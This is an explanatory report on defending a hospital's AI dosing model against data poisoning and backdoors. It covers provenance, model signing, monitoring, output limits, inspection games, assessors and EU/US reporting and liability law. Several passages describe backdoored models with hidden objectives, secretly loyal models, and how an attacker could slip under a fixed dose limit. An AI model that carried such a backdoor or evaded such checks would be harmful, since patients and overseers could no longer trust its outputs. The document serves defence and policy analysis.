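If a repaired model passes its tests, the hospital is back where it was before the poisoning, when a good score had persuaded everyone to trust the model. To justify using the model again, the hospital has to explain how its evidence bears specifically on poisoning. Safety engineers would write an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use.

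The hospital's case could argue that the current version of the dosing model is acceptably protected against poisoning when it recommends blood-thinner doses and a pharmacist reviews them. The hospital would need to define "acceptably" with a number. Since nobody knows how likely poisoning is, the hospital could choose a target that doesn't depend on the likelihood. For example, if someone has poisoned the model, fewer than five of the resulting overdoses should reach patients before staff suspend it. The case covers only this version and use, so the hospital would have to review the case after any retraining.

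That claim is too broad to support directly, but the hospital can split it into five narrower ones.

| Claim | Evidence | What it would rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient records are the ones that hospitals supplied | Fingerprints taken when each hospital exported its records | Changes after export | False entries made before export |
| Nobody interfered with the final training | Training logs, and an assessor's repeat of the training | Weights altered after training | Poison in the records or the base model |
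| The model doses safely under test | 300 patients on each high-risk drug, and a scan | Frequent failures on those drugs, and many familiar backdoors | Rare triggers and new kinds of backdoor |
| Staff would notice poisoning in use | Pharmacists' corrections, sorted by drug each month | Months of repeated errors on one drug | A sudden attack, or a trigger unrelated to drugs |
| The hospital can stop using the model safely | A timed drill without the model | Too few staff to cover a short suspension | A long suspension |

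Several rows have the same gap. If the supplier started from published weights that already contained a backdoor, the records could be genuine and the training honest, and the tests could easily miss the trigger. Success on the first three claims is therefore weaker evidence than three independent successes. Microsoft also recommends several layers of protection, from securing model development to monitoring the model in use, and accepts that these layers can't eliminate every risk.

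*Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a preprint about defence and critical infrastructure, matches each threat with a control and the records an auditor should see. Against data poisoning, it recommends authenticating each source and checking data on arrival, with logs and signed statements as evidence. An auditor can use these records to check who supplied a patient's recorded dose and whether anyone changed it later, but not whether the dose was right.

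### Following the data

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and who changed it. To create one for patient records, each hospital would compute a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, of its file before sending it, much as Carlini and colleagues proposed for image datasets. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

The supplier then removes duplicates, converts units and combines the files. At each step it records the program it ran and the hashes of the input and output. If someone alters the heart-drug records in March, the file no longer matches the hash from its January export. An investigator can work through the steps to find where the change first appeared.

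If a corrupt clinician typed the false doses into the charts before the export, every hash would match. Provenance would still help with the repair, because the supplier could remove all of that clinic's records, including false ones nobody had identified.

Text from the web is harder to trace. A crawler can record a page's address and the date it collected the page, but it usually can't identify who wrote a comment there. Even a complete history of the file would then leave the comment's author unknown.

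### What a signature shows

A hash can reveal a change only if the hospital has the original model's hash for comparison. An attacker who replaces a model on a download site could also replace the published hash. A digital signature prevents this by tying the hash to whoever holds a secret key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, formalised a common format for signing models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The signing program lists all the model's files, including its weights and settings, with a hash for each. It then signs the whole list once with the publisher's private key. The hospital recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key, which anyone may have.

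If an attacker changes one weight, the hash of the file containing it no longer matches the signed list of hashes. If the attacker also updates the list, the signature becomes invalid, and making a new one requires the private key. The signature is stored in a separate file, so a publisher can sign a model without repackaging it.

A stolen key would defeat model signing. OpenSSF recommends a service called Sigstore partly because publishers then have no long-term key to protect. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training system gets a certificate that is tied to the identity of a developer or a program and lasts only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also stores each signature in a transparency log, where the company can see whether a rogue employee has signed a model in its name, provided somebody reads the log.

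Maruseac and colleagues say a valid signature shows that the model came from the expected source and "has not subsequently been tampered with". This rules out only tampering after the model was signed. If someone altered the patient records in March and the supplier signed the finished model in May, the poisoned model would still pass every signature check the hospital ran.

Signing stops some simpler attacks. In OpenSSF's podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group's AI work, describes security researchers who uploaded malicious models under the name of Meta's Llama to show that a familiar name doesn't make a model trustworthy. He also mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by corrupting a checkpoint (a saved copy of a half-trained model) from which training then resumed. A signature on each checkpoint would have exposed the change, unless the saboteurs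 could also sign the corrupted copy.

The timing of the hospital's check also matters. One check may be enough if the hospital then keeps the model in storage that nobody can alter. On an ordinary server, someone could change the weights the next day. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* therefore lists signing without continued checks among the common failures, and Maruseac hopes that model-loading software will eventually verify a model every time it loads one.

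Adoption of signing is patchy. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, although Maruseac gives the date as April. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also integrated the format. These examples don't show what share of all models are signed. Hugging Face, the largest public repository, hosted over a million models by September 2024. In July 2026, Maruseac still described adoption by repositories and other tools as work to be done.

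### Component inventories

A component inventory, or bill of materials, lists what went into a product. For the dosing model, it would list the exact versions of the base model, each set of patient records and the software. If researchers find a backdoor in a base model, the hospital can search its inventories to learn whether the sepsis model also uses that base model.

If the lists are accurate, that search would settle much of the hospital's uncertainty about which other systems to distrust. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that the two common inventory formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic verification. A supplier could list one base model and ship another, either dishonestly or because someone forgot to update a spreadsheet.

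OpenSSF wants to generate inventories automatically from signed records made during training. For example, a record would show which dataset a model was trained on. Software could then trace every product that depends on a suspect component, which Maruseac calls finding the "blast radius". The records could also include test results, so the hospital could check that a supplier's 97% score belongs to the version it received.

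The format is unfinished. One proposal puts each signed statement on its own line in a single document, but Maruseac notes that somebody could delete a line. A supplier might leave out a failed safety test, and every remaining signature would still be valid. The hospital should therefore decide in advance which statements it expects and treat a missing one as a failure.

### Repeating the training and watching the corrections

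Signed records show what the supplier claims to have done in training. An assessor can test this by repeating the final training with the recorded data, program and settings, then running the retrained and released models on the same 100,000 charts. The weights may differ slightly because computers may do the arithmetic in a different order, but the doses should nearly always agree. A large disagreement on heart-drug patients would suggest that someone had altered the released model. If the poison was in the records, both models would give the same overdose.

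Once the model is in use, the pharmacists' corrections are the most direct evidence about it. In the earlier figures, they corrected about 40 of the backdoor's overdoses and 560 ordinary errors a year. A clean model would need only about one correction a year for patients on this drug, so a simple rule could raise an alarm whenever a drug this rare accounts for three corrections in a month.

If the overdoses arrive at random, the rule has about a 65% chance of raising the alarm in the first month and 88% by the end of the second. That is much faster than the 6 to 12 months that Abtahi and colleagues estimated for discovery. With 1,000 equally rare drugs, the rule would also raise one or two false alarms a year, which the pharmacists could easily investigate. But about 13 overdoses a month would reach patients before the alarm, so monitoring alone would miss the hospital's target of fewer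 than five. Monitoring would also not help against a trigger phrase unless someone thought to sort the charts by wording.

### Limiting what a poisoned model can do

The hospital can also limit the harm without knowing whether the model is clean. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, concludes that no combination of current methods makes general-purpose AI as reliable as critical uses require. In discussing how people might lose control of AI, it lists three features of a deployment that affect the danger: how critical its surroundings are, what resources the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. A hospital can restrict a poisoned model's resources and permissions too.

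The credential-stealing agents described earlier needed to connect to an outside address. On a computer that could connect only to the hospital's record system, their backdoor would still have activated, but the credentials would not have reached that address. An attacker might find another route, such as a shared document that outsiders can read, so the hospital would have to restrict such routes too.

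The dosing model needs permission only to recommend a dose. If it could also program the pump that delivers the drug, a backdoor could cause a harmful dose to be given without a pharmacist checking it. The hospital can add a small separate program that compares each recommendation with the old dosing formula. This program holds any dose more than 50% above the formula's until a pharmacist has calculated the correct dose by hand.

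Suppose that each year this program holds 90% of the backdoor's 200 overdoses and 3% of all other doses. Pharmacists would need about 250 hours to work out the doses in that 3%. They would overlook four in five of the 20 overdoses the program misses, so about 16 a year would reach patients, compared with 160 without the program. Since the pharmacists would be correcting about 15 overdoses of the same drug a month, they should notice the pattern within weeks. By then, one or two overdoses would probably have reached patients, which meets the target.

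A sudden attack is harder to handle. If an attacker put a trigger phrase into 200 charts on one day, about 16 overdoses could reach patients before anyone looked for a pattern. The program normally holds about eight doses a day, so the hospital could have it suspend the model automatically once it has held 30 in a day. By then, about 33 triggered charts would have gone through, and fewer than three overdoses would have reached patients. However, anyone who could trigger the backdoor could also shut the model down.

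These estimates depend on the 90% figure, which is invented. An attacker who knew the 50% limit could aim for doses 45% above the formula, and none would be held. The hospital therefore has to base the limit on how large an overdose patients can tolerate. It also needs a lower limit, since too little blood thinner can allow a clot. Even so, the limit has an advantage over a scan, because the pharmacists can test it directly by feeding the program excessive doses, without knowing the trigger.

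### Where to look when an attacker adapts

A supplier can't inspect every record closely, and attackers can learn to avoid a fixed inspection routine. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose treating the problem as a Stackelberg security game, where a defender commits to a plan for using limited resources and an attacker studies the plan before choosing a target. The defender can randomize inspections, so the attacker may know how often each target is inspected but not which one is next.

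The model requires four values for each target: the attack's value to the defender and to the attacker, each with and without an inspection. In a simple version, the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss. For example, the dosing supplier might get records from two contractors and be able to inspect one of them each month. Tampering with contractor A's records would cause 300 overdoses, and tampering with B's would cause 100. An inspection would always find the tampering and prevent the harm.

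If the supplier inspects A with probability c and otherwise inspects B, the expected harm is 300(1 − c) from attacking A and 100c from attacking B. The supplier does best when these are equal, at c = 0.75.

| Inspection plan | Expected overdoses if A is the target | Expected overdoses if B is the target |
|---|---|---|
| Always inspect A | 0 | 100 |
| Inspect each half the time | 150 | 50 |
| Inspect A 75% of the time, at random | 75 | 75 |

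An attacker who knows the plan chooses the larger figure in each row, so the random plan limits the harm to 75 overdoses. Always inspecting the more dangerous contractor would allow 100, and dividing the effort equally would allow 150.

The answer changes if inspections find only half of all tampering. The supplier should then inspect A every month, because even with monthly inspections the expected harm from attacking A is 150 overdoses, compared with 100 from attacking B. Any time spent on B would help the attacker. The supplier therefore needs to know roughly how well its inspections work before dividing its effort, and for hidden triggers it often won't know.

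Kim and colleagues apply the same idea to people who test finished models. If the hospital always tested the same fifty drugs, an attacker could target a different one. The hospital should test the most dangerous drugs most often but include others at random. Kim and colleagues also criticise fixed filters for encouraging attackers to write poison that scores just below the threshold.

Their paper is a proposal. Airport police and the US Coast Guard have used such games to plan patrols, but a patrol planner has a clearer idea of how much harm an attack on each target would do. For training data, Kim and colleagues say that someone would have to estimate how much each record affects the model's behaviour, perhaps while dishonest contributors work together. They also admit that they assume a very strong attacker. A plan designed for such an attacker should also hold up against a less informed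 one, though it may include unnecessary precautions.

### Independent assessors

The supplier has an interest in a favourable assurance case, and the hospital may lack the skill to judge one. An outside assessor can help, but only with enough access. An assessor who can only submit charts and read the doses faces the same limits as the pharmacists. The assessor needs the model's weights to scan it, and the base model's weights to compare the two. The assessor also needs the patient records, the program and the logs to check provenance and repeat the training. The assessor should also talk to the supplier's staff, since a list of authorised users won't show that four people share a password.

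With this access, a careless assessor could leak patient records, and a dishonest one could study the model's weaknesses or tamper with it. The supplier can reduce these risks by having the assessor work on a copy, on a machine without network access. The assessor's report should include the hash of the version examined, so the hospital can tell whether it received the same one.

If the supplier pays for an assessment, an assessor who reports problems may lose a client. If the hospital pays, the assessor has less reason to please the supplier, but every customer may end up paying for the same work. If an assessment cost $200,000, for example, a hundred hospitals could share it for $2,000 each and choose the assessor themselves, provided the supplier agreed to give access. Public or charitable money could also fund assessments. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*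 urges funders to support independent assessors, especially non-profit ones.

The same report, from a non-profit coalition, argues that even a rigorous evaluation may not be enough if people don't trust whoever carried it out. It recommends that professional bodies keep public registers of members, test their competence regularly, investigate complaints and publish disciplinary results. It also recommends requiring assessors to insure against professional mistakes, once insurers offer suitable cover. Since the report still asks policymakers to develop a common framework of skills, a hospital probably can't yet rely on a recognised qualification.

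Registers and discipline are evidence of general competence and honesty, but the hospital also needs to know whether an assessor can find a backdoor. A professional body could measure this by sending assessors a mix of clean and deliberately poisoned models, as TrojAI did with scanning programs. By the rule of three, an assessor who found all the backdoors in 30 poisoned models could still miss up to 10% of similar ones. The body would also have to count false alarms, because otherwise an assessor who called every model poisoned would get a perfect score.

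### Whether security measures will be enough

For a small dosing model, an assessor can repeat the final training and a simple program can limit the doses. Both are harder for the most capable general-purpose models, and researchers disagree about how well anyone can protect these models from tampering. Bengio and colleagues define tampering as interference with a system's development that changes its behaviour in use. Tampering may plant a backdoor or a hidden objective that guides the model's behaviour. They say the feasibility of tampering in practice "has not been established", although experiments have produced models with simple hidden objectives.

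Some researchers expect hidden objectives to be hard to detect. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that a few people could seize power using AI systems with "secret loyalties", which covertly serve a particular person or group. As Bengio and colleagues summarise the technical argument, a more capable model could carry out more sophisticated behaviour for whoever tampered with it. A backdoor that always prints the same sentence has a fixed output that a scanner can search for, but a secretly loyal model might act differently in every situation.

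Bengio and colleagues cite *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* both for the view that security measures will be enough and for the opposing worry. Evan Miyazono wrote the 2025 brief for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. It calls hidden triggers the biggest risk as AI enters critical economic and military work, and says that neither industry nor academia is making enough progress, given how quickly organisations are adopting the technology. But it also proposes a $250 million pilot programme and suggests that solving this problem could radically improve AI security and reliability. The brief therefore supports the view that protection is achievable if someone funds it, but gives no reason to think that today's measures are adequate.

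A good argument for that optimism is that a tamperer has to reach the data, the training system or the weights, and a developer can restrict and record access to all of them. The developer doesn't have to recognise a hidden objective if it can stop anyone from planting one. These controls work best against outsiders and junior staff. Public web text is an exception because anyone can add to it without breaking into anything.

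The argument is much weaker if the person tampering with the data runs the company. A project head could approve the altered data, authorise the training and have the result signed, and every record would be in order. Davidson and colleagues worry about such powerful insiders. The earlier proof about undetectable backdoors also assumes an attacker who controls the training. The two sides may therefore disagree less about the technology than about which attackers the security measures must stop.

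Developers could narrow the disagreement by running an exercise with two teams. The first, with a senior employee's access, would try to plant a hidden objective in a copy of a leading model while the company's normal controls stayed in place. The second would then examine that copy and several clean ones without knowing which was which. If the controls stopped the first team, or the second team reliably found the altered copy, the optimists would have better evidence than they have now. If neither happened, a hospital building on such a model should rely mainly on limits to what the model can do.

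## Laws, standards and duties to report

The hospital depends on its supplier for most of the evidence about how the dosing model was made, and a supplier that finds altered records has little commercial reason to disclose them. A law can require the supplier to guard against tampering, prove that it did so, monitor the model, report problems and compensate patients. As of December 2026, however, most of the documents that mention poisoning are voluntary guidance, and the main EU duties that mention it do not start until 2027 or 2028.

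### Duties to prevent poisoning

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and systems that help run critical infrastructure. *Article 15* requires these systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Paragraph 5 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data (data poisoning) and on pre-trained components (model poisoning).

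The dosing supplier's altered patient records would be data poisoning, and a backdoor in published weights would be model poisoning. A false guideline in a retrieval store fits neither term, though the general duty to resist outside tampering should cover it. It is less clear whether insiders are covered. A clerk with permission to edit the records may not be an "unauthorised third party", and a project head who approves false data is even less likely to be one. A court might still apply the list of measures to insiders, because the list isn't expressly limited to outsiders.

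The EU AI Act treats accidental faults in one paragraph and attacks in the next. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers usually study both as threats to robustness, because either can change a model's outputs through its training data. A supplier often can't tell a shortcut the model learned by accident from one an attacker planted, so it would do better to guard against both than to argue over which paragraph applies.

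None of this binds the dosing supplier yet, because in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws. Dosing software would normally count as a medical device, so the later date would apply.

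Even then, systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. A supplier that starts selling a model in July 2028 could keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 15, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining on new patient records, which is how the poison reached the hospital, would count as a significant change. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 which product laws already give equal protection, and it can then limit Article 15 for the products they cover.

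The United States relies more on guidance. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, describes a 2025 information sheet on AI data security from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners. The sheet addresses poisoning and recommends that organisations verify the provenance of data when they collect it and check its quality. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks also covers poisoning in detail and provides a shared vocabulary, but it imposes no duties. According to ExecutiveGov, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 "mandates" secure design in safety-critical uses. As a policy plan, it can direct federal agencies but can't bind a hospital's supplier.

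Congress has gone further for defence. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it buys, which must address supply-chain risks, including data poisoning. Contractors must follow the framework once the Pentagon puts it into their contracts.

Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, names data poisoning as a threat developers should plan for. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and then into a European standard, EN 304 223. Both are also voluntary, but a hospital can make the standard binding on its supplier by writing it into the purchase contract. That may be the quickest way for an EU hospital to get an enforceable promise about poisoning before 2028.

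### What a supplier has to prove

Article 15 requires suppliers to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The dosing supplier could truthfully declare 97%, but pharmacists could not learn from that figure how accurate the system is for patients on the heart drug. The article does not specify how many tests suppliers must run or what rate of hidden failures is acceptable.

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in such details, and a company that follows one can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. These standards are late, which the Omnibus gives as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties, along with delays in setting up national authorities. Until the standards arrive, a supplier and an assessor can reasonably disagree about how much protection against poisoning is "appropriate".

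A poorly designed standard could be worse than none. If it accepted a test on 10,000 past patients as proof of resilience, the poisoned dosing model could pass and be legally presumed to comply. A standard that required signed records of the data and an independent repeat of the training would at least rule out some ways of tampering.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) names data poisoning in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI medical devices as one of the threats that makers should address when they apply to sell a device. The guidance isn't binding. Federal law does require makers of connected devices to plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses and to list their software components, but it doesn't name poisoning, and a list of software could easily omit a poisoned dataset.

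Illinois' audit law applies to large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It would not cover a small dosing supplier, so it could help the hospital only if the supplier built on one of those companies' models and the auditors examined the data and weights as well as written procedures.

### Monitoring that depends on how people count

The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan and instead required it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Suppliers therefore have much freedom over what they measure, and their choice can determine whether anyone finds a backdoor.

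Article 88 of the European Union's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), already requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant rise in minor incidents or expected side-effects if it could significantly affect the balance of benefit and risk. Suppose the hospital's 100,000 yearly doses normally lead to 1,000 minor bleeds, and the backdoor adds 50. A count of that size typically varies by about 32 a year by chance, so a total of 1,050 wouldn't be significant. But if all 50 extra bleeds were among patients on the heart drug, who normally have about two, chance could not plausibly explain the increase in that group.

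The supplier has to report the second result but not the first, although both involve the same patients and the same bleeds. A manufacturer that looks only at totals could meet its reporting duty as it understands it and never discover the poisoning.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

The AI Act and medical device law define a serious incident differently. Under the AI Act, as quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm to health, or certain other kinds of damage. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2023-3* (2023) explains that a device incident is also serious if it "might have led or might lead" to death or a serious decline in someone's health, so the device definition covers near misses.

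Device law also covers harm that a device causes through a human decision. HALMED's *Medical Devices*, a page from Croatia's medicines regulator, quotes a definition of "incident" that includes harm from a medical decision based on a device's results. A pharmacist's approval of an overdose therefore doesn't exempt the dosing supplier from reporting it.

The table compares the deadlines. These are outer limits, because under both laws the supplier must report as soon as it sees a likely causal link.

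| What the supplier knows | Medical device | Other high-risk AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner flagged the model, but nobody has found a wrong output | Unclear | No serious incident |
| The model recommended dangerous overdoses, and staff stopped them all | 15 days | No serious incident |
| A person suffered serious harm | 10 days if the harm was unanticipated, otherwise 15 | 15 days |
| A person died | 10 days | 10 days |

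The first row is unclear because a suspicious scan may not be a malfunction. But under Article 87 of the device regulation, a manufacturer that is unsure whether a potential incident is reportable must report it anyway. The deadline shortens to two days if there is a serious threat to public health.

*Article 73* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, allows two days to report a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. That wording could exclude many incidents. If a poisoned forecast caused a blackout that engineers fixed by evening, the grid operator's supplier might argue that the disruption was reversible.

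For AI medical devices, Article 73 applies only to breaches of fundamental rights, so injuries from the dosing model are reported under device law. The supplier doesn't have to report the same injury twice, and patients are covered by device law's wider definition of a reportable incident. Incidents on a grid fall under the AI Act's narrower definition.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's reporting duty, which the Omnibus didn't postpone. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start later, and older systems are exempt, so the duty will probably have little to apply to before December 2027. The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on it in September 2025, after the Act's own deadline of 2 August.

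Under both laws, the reporting period begins only when someone becomes aware of an incident. A supplier that doesn't know about the backdoor therefore misses no deadline, even if patients have been bleeding for a year.

Once a supplier has reported an incident under Article 73, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. Device law has a similar rule. These rules matter for poisoning because unlearning or retraining could erase the evidence. The supplier can still switch the model off and try repairs on a copy.

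American device rules also cover some near misses, which manufacturers have to report but hospitals do not. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries, normally within 10 working days, but not malfunctions alone, so a hospital that caught every overdose would have no duty under these rules to tell the FDA.

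### What an injured patient can claim

Patients in the EU can seek compensation under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It treats software as a product and holds manufacturers liable for defects even if they weren't careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when judging this.

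Member states had to pass national laws implementing the directive by 9 December 2026. By June, only Hungary had done so, and ten other countries had published drafts, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland's government had said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that it had not published a draft by 4 December.

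The new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (Several law firms write "after 9 December", but a May 2026 correction to the directive gives the earlier date.) The 1985 directive still governs older products, though a substantial modification after 8 December 2026 may bring them under the new rules. A patient whose hospital bought the model in 2025 may therefore have to argue about whether the poisoned update was a substantial modification.

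Suppose a patient bleeds after taking a dose calculated by a model that the new rules cover. She must still prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective. Once the defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused her injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury, as excessive doses of blood thinner typically cause bleeding.

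The court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons and the claimant shows that they are likely. The supplier may rebut any of these presumptions. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes the Boston Scientific case of 2015, in which the EU's highest court held that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that a particular one was faulty. By analogy, the claimant might not need to show what went wrong in her hospital's copy of the model.

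A court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Article 15 of the AI Act could be such a requirement, but not for a medical device before August 2028. The Omnibus has therefore delayed both the duty and one route to compensation. Until that date, the patient has to rely on other safety laws or the remaining presumptions.

The supplier can't reduce its liability to the person harmed by blaming the attacker. It also can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect appeared after the original sale if the defect came from a software update within its control, as the poisoning did here.

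The supplier's best defence is that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence should fail for the heart-drug backdoor, because a test on a few hundred patients taking the drug would have exposed it. It is much stronger for a trigger phrase that no known test or scan could find, so a patient could have a weaker claim because the attacker was more skilful. Her lawyers might answer that the supplier could have discovered the tampering by comparing the records with the originals, even without finding the trigger. No court has had to decide whether that is enough to defeat the defence, and the directive lets member states restrict the defence in some circumstances.

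An injured patient has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. This helps her when poisoning is hidden, since she may blame a drug for years before suspecting the AI system. But The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes an overall limit of ten years, or 25 if the injury itself is slow to appear.

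Other claims depend mostly on national law. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). In Britain, the Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products. It expects to report in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate.

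### When the hospital finds the poison

Suppose that in March 2027 a pharmacist at an EU hospital sorts the corrections by drug and finds the overdoses. The supplier traces them to false records in a dataset it bought from another company.

| Who | Whom they tell | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The supplier and the national device authority | National law decides; EU device law only tells states to encourage such reports |
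| Supplier | The device authority, about the incident | 15 days, or sooner in the cases described above |
| Supplier | The device authority, before it withdraws or corrects the model for safety reasons | In advance, unless the action is urgent |
| Company that sold the records | Its other customers | No deadline in the AI Act or device law |

The hospital may also have to report the poisoning under cybersecurity law. Under the EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, many hospitals must warn a national authority within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and send a fuller notice within 72 hours. An incident can count as significant if it could cause serious disruption or damage, so the duty can apply before any patient is harmed. The hospital and the authority may disagree about whether poisoning at another company counts as an incident in the hospital's own systems.

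If the supplier doesn't answer, the hospital can still report to the device authority. The authority has to pass the warning to the manufacturer, and it can demand a report if it disagrees with the manufacturer's view that the incident isn't serious. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* describes a stricter rule for AI systems in the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, under which a user who gets no reply from the supplier within 24 hours takes over the supplier's duty to report.

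The last row of the table shows the most serious gap. If the sepsis model's supplier bought the same records, it needs to know at once, but the data seller would be obliged to warn it only if a contract or some other law required it. Data-protection law may help if the attacker altered real patients' records, which can count as a personal data breach, but it would help less if the attacker added invented patients.

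Different rules would apply if the poison came from a general-purpose model that the EU classes as posing systemic risk. The model's developer must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. A developer of a small open model has no such duty.

The patients claim first against the supplier, or against the data seller if a court accepts that the dataset was a defective component. A court may not accept this, because the directive covers software and intangible components but not mere information. If both companies are liable, a patient can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other. A supplier that had built on free model weights published outside any commercial activity would have nobody upstream to claim from under the directive.

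The hospital can't claim for its own losses under the directive, because only natural persons can. If it goes three months without the model, its pharmacists would need about 2,100 hours to calculate doses by hand, which would cost about €104,000 at €50 an hour. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at €40,000, the hospital bears the other €64,000. The supplier can't use such a cap against an injured patient. The hospital may also owe patients compensation under national law if its staff were careless, for instance if they ignored repeated corrections for the same drug.

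### Whether disclosure does more harm than silence

A supplier that finds the backdoor may prefer to fix it quietly. Public disclosure could make staff at many hospitals distrust sound models, much as warnings in experiments lowered trust, and it could alert an attacker whom investigators are still trying to identify. It would also give hoaxers a believable story to copy. Hershkovitz's argument that suspicion alone can help an adversary also supports caution about disclosure.

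If the supplier stays silent, patients at other hospitals remain exposed. If 100 hospitals use the poisoned version and 160 overdoses a year reach patients in each, there are 16,000 overdoses a year, or about 300 for every week the supplier waits. A hospital that learns which drug is affected can stop using the model for patients on that drug the same day. If its pharmacists also become too cautious about other patients, they mostly lose time. The case for telling affected hospitals immediately is very strong, even if they stop trusting the supplier.

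Telling the public is a closer call. Whether a cover-up damages confidence more than disclosure would depends on whether anyone exposes it. Suppose disclosure would cut the share of doses that staff accept by 10 percentage points, and an exposed cover-up would cut it by 40. Silence would then preserve more confidence on average if the chance of exposure were below 25%. That chance is probably higher. If 20 people know about the backdoor and each independently has a 5% chance of revealing it within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 64%.

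These figures are invented, and no experiment has compared hospitals that disclosed a poisoning with hospitals that hid one. The calculation also overstates the benefit of silence, because it counts all trust as worth keeping, even misplaced trust in a model nobody has repaired.

The law allows a supplier to report to the authority and warn affected hospitals first, then publish once the hospitals have suspended the model for the patients at risk. The supplier can do so without accepting blame, since, according to act legal, the Commission's position on general-purpose models is that reporting an incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice about its draft guidance, includes building public trust among the aims of incident reporting. The supplier can't delay publication for long, though, because patients who have already had an overdose may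 need a check-up and can't ask for one if they don't know.

The content of a supplier's announcement matters as much as its timing. An announcement of "a security incident affecting AI services" would give hospitals no more to check than a vague anonymous warning does. If the announcement includes the drug's name, the model versions, the dates and the fingerprint of the poisoned dataset, the sepsis model's supplier can search its records and tell the hospital whether it used the same data.
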